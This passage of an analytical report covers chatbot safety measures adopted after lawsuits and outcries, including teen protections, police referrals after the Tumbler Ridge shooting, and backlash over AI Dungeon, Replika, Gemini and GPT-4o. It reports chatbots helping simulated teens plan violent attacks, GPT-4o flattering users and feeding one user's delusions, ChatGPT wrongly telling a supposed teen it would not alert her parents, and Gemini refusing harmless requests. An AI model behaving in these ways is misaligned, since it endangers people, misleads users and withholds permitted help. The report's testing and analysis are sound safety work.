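| Garcia sued Character.AI | 22 October 2024 | Messages about a suicide hotline and reminders of time spent | 22 October 2024 |
| Two Texas families sued Character.AI | 9 December 2024 | A separate, more cautious model for teenagers | 12 December 2024 |
| The Raines sued OpenAI | 26 August 2025 | Plans for helping users in distress, including parental controls | 26 August 2025 |
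| US senators proposed a ban on AI companions for minors | 28 October 2025 | An end to open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI | 29 October 2025 |

No company can design a model for teenagers in three days, so some of this work must have begun earlier. The companies may also have known that the lawsuits were coming, because journalists and lawyers often contact companies beforehand. The lawsuits probably mainly affected when the companies announced safeguards, and perhaps how quickly they finished them. OpenAI wrote in its August post that recent cases weighed heavily on it and that it was important to share more "now".

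OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, about five weeks after the Raine lawsuit. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can change some settings and block use at certain hours. Parents cannot read the conversations, but according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), they may receive an alert in rare cases when the company's software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

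These controls do not help teenagers whose parents have not linked an account, and they depend on OpenAI knowing which users are teenagers. On 16 September 2025, the day Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified in the Senate, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. Fairplay (2025), a group that campaigns against marketing to children, replied that "just labeling something a teen version does not make it safe for teens".

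OpenAI made more changes after the first reaction had passed. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) reported that the company gave its models new rules for users under 18 in December 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would automatically move users to the under-18 version if its software estimated that they were minors.

Character.AI went further than OpenAI. From 25 November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, though they could still use other features, such as making videos. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons. It was also facing several lawsuits, and minors made up no more than about a tenth of its users, so it probably had more to gain from a ban than a company with many teenage customers. Some users who lost their characters were distressed or angry.

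In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The lawsuits, the loss of younger users and competition from general chatbots may all have contributed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that Disney had offered $20 million to license the technology, and that the technology would probably survive the company. In early December Character.AI announced that another bidder had won its platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would continue but that minors' accounts and data would not move to the buyer.

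### Laws on companion chatbots

Garcia campaigned for a California law that the governor signed in October 2025. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, but its definition could include a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. New York had passed a similar law earlier that year.

| | New York | California |
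|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Suicide and self-harm | The company must have a way to detect signs of either and refer users to a crisis service | The company must have a procedure for preventing such content and referring users to a crisis service, and must publish it |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | At the start of a conversation and every three hours | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled, and every three hours for known minors |
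| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images for known minors |
| Reports | None | Yearly figures on crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Neither law requires a company to test a chatbot before releasing it or to prove that its crisis procedure works. If the chatbot interrupts the conversation every three hours, a company could follow both laws and still let it encourage a lonely teenager to talk all night. On the day he signed California's law, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He was concerned that the bill could amount to a ban.

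In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had been promoting rival ballot measures in California, agreed to support a single one. It would have required companies to check users' ages and prevent emotional manipulation of children and simulated romance with them. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it would also have banned advertising aimed at children and required independent safety audits. The measure would have applied to OpenAI's competitors too, which may partly explain the company's support.

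Federal law still does not specifically require companies to test chatbots for harm to children. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation, wants Congress to create a duty of care. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors and publish the results of their safety tests. The duty would cover more than a list of required messages, but companies and courts would have to work out which precautions were reasonable.

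### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's new Youth AI Safety Institute had tested teenage accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period. In October, the institute's report *ChatGPT for Teens* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s.

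The mental health part of the test had 390 different prompts. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of them should be answered with a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The table shows how often ChatGPT, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, included each kind of help in its answers to those 201 prompts.

| The answer... | Before the launch | After the launch |
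|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| gave at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six answers, which could easily be chance because a chatbot's answers vary. Hotline referrals fell by about 20 answers, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the change varied widely by topic. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about drugs and alcohol.

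The new protections may not have caused these changes, since the researchers acknowledge that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two periods. Their standard was also demanding, requiring ChatGPT to provide a resource in 95% of the cases that warranted one. ChatGPT failed to meet it on three of the five most serious kinds of harm, both before and after the launch.

The results were better on whether ChatGPT would help a teenager come to harm. It generally refused to give methods of self-harm or take part in explicit sexual roleplay, and the expert reviewers judged much of its advice sound. Its main weakness in a crisis was failing to put the user in touch with someone who could help.

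The researchers also tested the alerts to parents. They opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and had testers pose as teenagers who described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the parents' accounts received no alerts.

By contrast, two accounts that the researchers had used for weeks produced four alerts between them, two before the launch and two after it. The researchers concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, so a teenager's first mention of suicide may not trigger one. OpenAI told them that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. This could explain why some of the new accounts produced no alerts, but others had been linked for longer. The tests produced too few alerts to establish what triggers them. Even if OpenAI's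 explanation is right, a parent who links an account during a crisis may wrongly assume that the alerts are already working.

Age estimation also failed in the test. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and used them for seven days to discuss topics like middle-school homework. They sent about 1,000 prompts, and in some they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its answers, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the version for teenagers. At the end of October, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened its age estimation and would keep checking accounts for new signs of a user's age. The criticism may have encouraged these changes, but the company was also facing lawsuits and had already been working on the system for a year.

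Common Sense Media says the institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but that the institute has full control over what it publishes. Its poor rating of ChatGPT suggests that OpenAI's money did not buy a favourable result. OpenAI also fact-checked a draft. The numbers are more informative than the overall rating, which reflects the institute's judgement of how serious each failure could be.

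### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life.

By 21 February the press had learned that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had detected possible signs of violence, but that the company had not referred her to the police. Staff had debated doing so, according to the Wall Street Journal. She later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

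At first, people were angrier about what OpenAI had known and failed to do than about anything ChatGPT had written. Banning the account made the company look worse in one respect, because it proved that someone there had considered the account dangerous enough to close. If OpenAI had never looked at the conversations, it could have truthfully said that it didn't know about the danger.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

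### When OpenAI tells the police

Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral to the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers now consider that someone may be about to commit violence even if the person has not mentioned a target, a means or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

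OpenAI confirmed in April that the risk still has to be credible and imminent. The main difference is in the evidence reviewers need. Reviewers using the old criteria might have found no imminent plan if a user repeatedly described wanting to shoot people but never mentioned a place or a date. They can now consider the rest of the conversation and decide that the danger is serious enough to report.

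The outcry probably did not cause most of this change. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would have been before the shooting. If so, the company had already recognised a weakness in its rules but had not reported this user. She did not mention in her letter any review of earlier bans under the new criteria, which might have led staff to the account while the user was still alive.

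The outcry had a clearer influence on OpenAI's other promises. O'Leary wrote that the company would set up a direct contact with Canadian police because the ministers had asked for one. OpenAI also promised to get better at finding banned users who return, review the thresholds its software uses, and refer people in distress to local services. It made these promises less than a week after the press reported the ban. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it has kept the ones about detection.

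### Lawsuits over the shootings

The family of a girl seriously injured in the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI for negligence. In September 2026, thirty more people joined the legal action, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia then sued the company as well (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

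The plaintiffs sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company wanted the cases heard in British Columbia because they raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. These issues also affect how much it mattered that OpenAI did not alert the police in June, since a report would have helped only if the police had acted on it and the effect had lasted eight months.

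In December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company also accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively.

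The refusals are evidence that ChatGPT's training often worked. But if many of the requests were violent, so many refusals could also support the plaintiffs' case, because OpenAI would have had a clear warning. Outsiders cannot settle this without reading the conversations.

On 3 December a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected a request to keep all of the attacker's conversations secret. Her order will make public the court papers that discuss the conversations, without details about weapons or the names of certain people. The two sides still had to negotiate over the full logs, so CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) makes the ruling sound more complete than it was. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

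OpenAI also faces legal action over an earlier shooting, which killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Victims' families allege that ChatGPT gave the attacker detailed advice as he planned it. The company denies responsibility, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter*. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of the company over the shooting.

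The two cases concern different safeguards. If the Florida allegations are true, ChatGPT should have refused to answer, and better training or filters might have helped. In Tumbler Ridge, the main complaint is that OpenAI did not report what it had found, which would still be a problem if the chatbot had refused every request.

### The "Killer Apps" test

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Killer Apps*, a test of ten chatbots it ran with CNN. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. The researchers included hints about the user's motives, such as racist remarks, to see whether the chatbots would consider them.

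Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Claude also tried to talk the user out of violence in 76% of its responses.

The results show that these chatbots often failed to connect a request with the user's apparent reason for making it. They don't measure how much the answers would help a real attacker, since some information is easy to find elsewhere and an answer can count as assistance even if it adds little. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings worrying but limited in scope and statistical rigour. With only 18 scenarios, the choice of scenarios could considerably affect a chatbot's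 score.

The researchers did the testing before the Tumbler Ridge shooting but published the results afterwards, when people were more likely to pay attention. Their summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, mentions the shooting. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also used the findings in its petition *AI platforms must stop harming people*, which asked the public to demand stronger safeguards, so the Center had an interest in alarming results.

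### Limits on information about weapons

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they showed no sign of violent intent. It would also give users less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers had obtained their weapons. The company said the limits on discussing past attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

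A fixed rule applies whatever the user's intentions. Someone planning an attack can claim to be writing a novel, and a chatbot has no reliable way to check. The rule prevents this excuse from working, but it also restricts real novelists and historians. OpenAI softened the rule by letting people ask how attacks affected communities and how to recognise warning signs.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may suspend an account after several such conversations. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence.

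OpenAI announced these limits more than eight months after the shooting, so they were not an immediate response to the outcry. British Columbia's lawsuit, filed in September, may have made the limits seem more urgent. The rules on past attacks also address a different problem from the one in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already identified and banned the user.

On 3 December, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to ask for five safeguards. They wanted chatbots to withhold information that could help someone commit gun violence, and to switch to a crisis procedure if a user mentioned guns and seemed violent or suicidal. They did not want users to be able to end this procedure by calling the conversation a game. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they also asked the companies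 to refer serious threats, have people review high-risk conversations, and publish and audit their firearm policies.

OpenAI had already announced versions of several of these measures. In April it described human review and said it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. The prosecutors objected that it had no mandatory policy requiring this. A company can weaken a voluntary policy without telling anyone, so their objection was partly about who sets the policy. Their letters do not bind the companies, but some signatories can bring criminal charges.

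### Should companies report more users to the police?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave nothing to compare this number with. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in September, so 200 referrals is about one for every five million users. To judge whether OpenAI reports too few people or too many, outsiders would also need to know how many cases reviewers examined and what the police found. OpenAI has promised its first report on violence prevention for early 2027.

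People who worry about privacy object that reporting more users to the police would harm many innocent people to find a few dangerous ones. Some users describe violent thoughts because the thoughts frighten them and they want help, and others are writing fiction or venting anger. If they expect the police to visit, they may stop talking about such thoughts to anyone. A visit can also be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

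The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a billion users are planning an attack. With a strict threshold, a company reports 90 of them and wrongly reports one in a million of the other users, or about 1,000 people. With a looser threshold, it reports 95 attackers but wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the others, or about 10,000 people. By loosening the threshold, the company would send the police to five more attackers and about 9,000 more people who were not planning anything.

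Supporters of wider reporting can reply that five attackers may kill dozens of people, while most mistaken visits end with a conversation. They can add that users lose much of their privacy before the police are involved, because software scans the conversations and employees read some of them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already done both. It then banned the user to protect its own service, but did not warn anyone who could protect her neighbours.

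Doctors and therapists face a similar conflict. In 1976 California's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty". A therapist does know the patient and is trained to assess danger, while a reviewer at OpenAI may see only text from a stranger. But OpenAI has experts to consult and may have months of conversations to read. In December 2026 it was still an open legal question whether chatbot companies owe a duty of care to people their users might hurt.

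The prosecutors suggested referrals to mental health crisis teams as an alternative to the police, and OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact to receive an alert. These options could reduce the harm of a mistaken report, which would make a lower threshold easier to defend. They may be less suitable when someone has a gun and seems ready to use it, or when the trusted contact is the person in danger.

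OpenAI has a different policy for suicide. In August 2025 it said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Adults who are a danger only to themselves have a stronger claim to privacy, and the police are often not the best people to help them. But the same person can be a danger to themselves and to others, as in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker also killed herself.

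Users need to know what threshold a company has chosen so they can decide what to confide. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although the account had parental alerts switched on. A teenager who believed this could reveal more than she wanted her parents to know, and might trust the chatbot less if they received an alert.

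## When does the public demand looser safeguards?

A safeguard can cause an outcry of its own if it annoys or hurts enough people. Users mostly complain about strict safeguards when a filter blocks harmless requests, when a change takes away a chatbot whose company or tone they valued, or when they think a developer is using a safeguard to push its politics.

Users often complain that AI tools block harmless content. Rowe and colleagues collected Reddit posts about AI harms and counted 24,513 about wrongly blocked content, more than about deepfake abuse and severe mental health crises combined. These counts are a poor guide to which problem is worse, because a user can complain within seconds of a chatbot refusing a harmless question, while victims of deepfakes often stay silent. But a developer who reads the forums will see more complaints about overblocking than about deepfake abuse or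 mental health crises.

### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text game in which players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. Its developer, a small Utah company called Latitude, used an OpenAI model. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI discovered in April 2021 that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and asked Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, however, Latitude claims that it started the discussion itself. Latitude then had to choose between building its own filter in a hurry and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked the violence common in adventure games.

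Players had complained about such scenes since the game's early months, but the revolt began only when Latitude switched on its own filter without warning at the end of April. The filter flagged an "8-year-old laptop". A player quoted in VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* could not have her character, a mother, hug her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of scenes the filter should have caught but missed.

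Many players were angrier about their privacy. Latitude's staff read private stories the filter had flagged, and could then read the same player's other stories. One player was using the game to deal with their own experience of child sexual abuse. The model also wrote unsafe text itself, because its training data contained unsafe material, and Latitude banned some people for that text.

In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories. It also reached a compromise with OpenAI under which one of Latitude's own models would answer any request that triggered OpenAI's filter, so the player could continue. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes this compromise. Latitude later changed its main supplier.

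Under AI Dungeon's current rules, nobody moderates private single-player stories, but the model still has limits on content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children. The game generates several continuations and shows one that passes the filter, so players rarely notice the filtering. Latitude could therefore end the surveillance and bans, which had caused much of the anger, without allowing the content OpenAI had objected to.

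### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika is an app that lets people create an AI companion. In January 2023 some users complained to VICE that their chatbots had become sexually aggressive. In early February Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check ages. Within days, users found that their chatbots no longer responded to erotic messages, a change the company had not warned them about.

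Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), a Reuters story, describes how the change affected Travis Butterworth, who considered himself married to his chatbot, Lily Rose. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied that the Italian order had prompted it. According to The Decoder, she argued that it was hard to make an unfiltered chatbot "really safe for everyone". Users replied that Replika's advertisements had promised erotic chat, and they collected copies as proof.

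On 24 March, about seven weeks after the removal, Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version (*AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*). She confirmed to Business Insider (2023) that newer users could not. This addressed the complaint of users who had lost the feature, at little cost to the company. It was a crude safeguard, because access depended on when users had joined rather than on how vulnerable they were.

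In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) estimated that about half of users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot, although Kuyda maintained that only a small portion treated the app as an "adult toy". They treated the removal as a natural experiment, since they could not have made such a change themselves. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and those who felt this more strongly tended to mourn more. Users also expected to mourn losing a companion more than losing other products.

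*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a later study of 30 disruptions to AI companions on various platforms. Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings immediately afterwards, and some of these reactions were worse when users had little support during the change. Posts are weak evidence of how many people were harmed. But if even some of the distress is genuine, a company that abruptly removes a feature to protect vulnerable users may hurt some of those users.

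### Gemini's pictures of people

Early image generators tended to reproduce stereotypes. In 2023 Bloomberg used one such generator, Stable Diffusion, to make thousands of pictures of workers, and found that the people shown in well-paid jobs mostly had light skin. Developers tried to correct this kind of bias. OpenAI had already adjusted its DALL·E 2 generator in 2022 to show a wider range of people when a request did not specify race or sex.

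Google's Gemini began making pictures of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were posting its pictures of Black Vikings, female popes and Second World War German soldiers of colour. Some also complained that it refused to draw white people. Google switched the feature off on 22 February.

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical period. This error made a correction for one bias look like another bias. Raghavan said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

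Testers could have caught the problem with the images of German soldiers by trying a few dozen historical requests. Google had probably concentrated on avoiding too little diversity, the failure that had embarrassed other companies. Its response to the outcry was stricter than the safeguard people had complained about, because for six months nobody could use Gemini to draw a person. In late August Google began restoring the feature, starting with paying customers, but still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children.

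### The order against "woke AI"

Gemini's pictures remained a political issue for much longer. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, though the order does not name Gemini.

The order covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). Supporters argue that a few companies should not build their own politics into tools that officials rely on. Critics reply that someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and that the order gives this decision to the government. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid,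 and gives no example from the political right.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director told agencies in December how to apply the order (Vought, 2025). Government Executive (2025) reported that they had to review existing contracts and update their internal policies by 11 March 2026. Axios (2025), in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, found the guidance much less political than the order, with the word "woke" appearing only in the order's title. The guidance also covers image and voice tools but exempts national security systems.

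Agencies have since started putting the principles into contracts. In March 2026 the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing proposed a standard AI clause, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. In May the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) set out how that department would apply the guidance. A company that breaks such a clause could lose the contract.

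It is hard to tell how much the order has changed the models, because some developers were already loosening their safeguards on political topics. Meta announced in April 2025, three months before the order, that its Llama 4 models refused under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for an earlier model. Meta may have done this to please users, or because it expected the new administration to object to refusals.

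### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the standard for 451 days. OpenAI presented the change as an upgrade, and the improvements it listed included one related to safety, less "unhealthy" emotional reliance. That April, OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o because the model was too flattering. After GPT-4o was removed, some users missed the warmth that had worried its critics.

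Users protested the loss of GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others had built their working methods around GPT-4o and suddenly lost them.

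Many posts were about the lack of choice. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Lai suggests that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. With so few posts, this is only weak evidence, and people who write "forced" may already be thinking in terms of rights.

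OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The protest clearly contributed to the decision. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had asked for more time to adapt and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth".

The dispute then moved to a more obvious safeguard. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. The switch might give someone in a crisis a safer answer, but someone who wanted to talk about a bad day could feel that a friend had left.

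On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that newer models had a better personality and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure makes the group look smaller than it was, because most people used ChatGPT for free and could not choose GPT-4o, and 0.1% of several hundred million daily users would still be several hundred thousand people.

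In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Posting peaked around the retirement in February, higher than in August, but this time OpenAI did not give in.

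The size of the protest therefore can't explain the different outcomes, although the hashtag was new in August and may have missed some of the early anger. By February OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and had replacements it considered good enough. It was also facing lawsuits over GPT-4o's conversations with people who later died by suicide, so keeping the model had become riskier. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which examines the users' claim that the newer models were colder, also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On this view, the protest was a sign of the problem. Many users found this view insulting, particularly those who had valued the model for their work.

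### Posts about lost companions

Rowe and colleagues found the same two peaks on Reddit. They classified 8,477 posts, about 1.5% of their collection, as grief over a chatbot companion that a company had withdrawn or changed. The number of these posts rose sharply in August 2025 and February 2026. There were smaller rises after Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors in October 2025 and when it phased out older models in April and May 2026.

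More than half of the posts came from three forums, two about ChatGPT and one about Character.AI, so they represent committed users better than ordinary ones. Some writers used the language of bereavement, but others rejected it. One user didn't want an "AI friend" and simply missed the old model's tone. Only some of the changes were safeguards. Character.AI's age limit was meant to protect users, but companies also retire old models to save money and effort.

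More posts were about losing a chatbot companion than about severe mental health crises, but the two kinds of harm are hardly comparable, and the posts can't include accounts from people who died.

### Adult content in ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, which had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. When critics objected, he replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He compared the plan to age ratings for films.

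The critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. Cuban doubted that parents would trust OpenAI to keep children out, while the campaign group was more concerned about the effects of artificial intimacy on adults. An age check that works well can answer Cuban's objection, but it doesn't address the campaign group's concern about adults.

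OpenAI delayed the feature twice. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

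The delay is a loss for adults who want to write erotic fiction or discuss sex frankly, and they can go to other chatbots with weaker safeguards. But OpenAI had good reason to be cautious. Its age estimation later failed the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, so some children might have been able to use an adult feature.

### Which side gets its way?

| Case | What critics of the safeguard wanted | What they got |
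|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | Fewer wrong flags and private stories | Both, after about four months |
| Replika | Erotic role-play | Its return after about seven weeks, for existing users |
| Gemini | Accurate pictures of people | No pictures of people for six months, then a gradual return |
| GPT-4o | The old model | Its return within a day for paying users, until February 2026 |
| Adult content in ChatGPT | Erotica for adults | A promise, on hold since March 2026 |

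Users who want looser safeguards can win quickly because they all notice a change on the same day, already share forums, and in many cases have subscriptions they can cancel. People harmed by a weak safeguard are scattered and may not find out about one another for months. Companies may also have a financial reason to side with the users. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) argues that a friendly chatbot brings in more engagement and revenue.

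People who want stricter safeguards are better organised and have stronger legal support than those who want looser ones. Prosecutors and new state laws have supported parents and campaigners, and families can sue over a death. Users who lose a favourite model usually have no legal claim, because the company's terms of service let it change the product. The main legal support for fewer restrictions is the order on "woke AI", which covers government purchases and would not have helped Replika's users or the defenders of GPT-4o.

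The number of people who want looser safeguards is hard to compare with the number who want stricter ones. Large majorities want AI tools to refuse requests for weapons instructions or undressed pictures of real people, but someone can support those refusals and still resent a filter that blocks a harmless story. The #keep4o accounts were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and each posted about ten times on average. They may have spoken for many others who didn't post, since several hundred thousand people were still choosing GPT-4o.

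In these cases, users were most successful when they wanted back something they had recently lost and the company could restore it for a limited group. They were least successful when the dispute involved children or suicide, because the company also had to consider courts and investors. Five well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, and unsuccessful complaints are less likely to be remembered.

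### Settings for different users

A developer can sometimes satisfy both sides by setting different safeguards for different users. Constantin reported, for example, that ChatGPT for Teens avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. Adults can keep a warmer chatbot.

Giving minors a stricter version of a chatbot depends on estimating age accurately. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors, and its software identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would put 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults in the strict version, and miss the other million minors. A third of the users in the strict version would be adults, who would have to prove their age to leave it, perhaps with an identity document they would rather not share.

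Age is also a rough measure of who needs protection. Allan Brooks was an adult when ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. A setting for warmth has a similar weakness, since a lonely user who is losing touch with reality may be the one who turns it up. Developers could let users choose the tone but keep the same safeguards against encouraging delusions or self-harm for everyone.

Companies can also make an unwelcome change less painful. Rowe and colleagues recommend giving notice, withdrawing a model gradually and letting users export their conversations. None of this requires weakening a safeguard, although a company may have to remove a dangerous feature before it has time to give notice. To address political complaints, developers can publish their system prompts. Users may still disagree about what a neutral answer is, but they can check whether the developer told the model to take a side.

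## Do safeguards adopted after an outcry work, and do they address the right risks?

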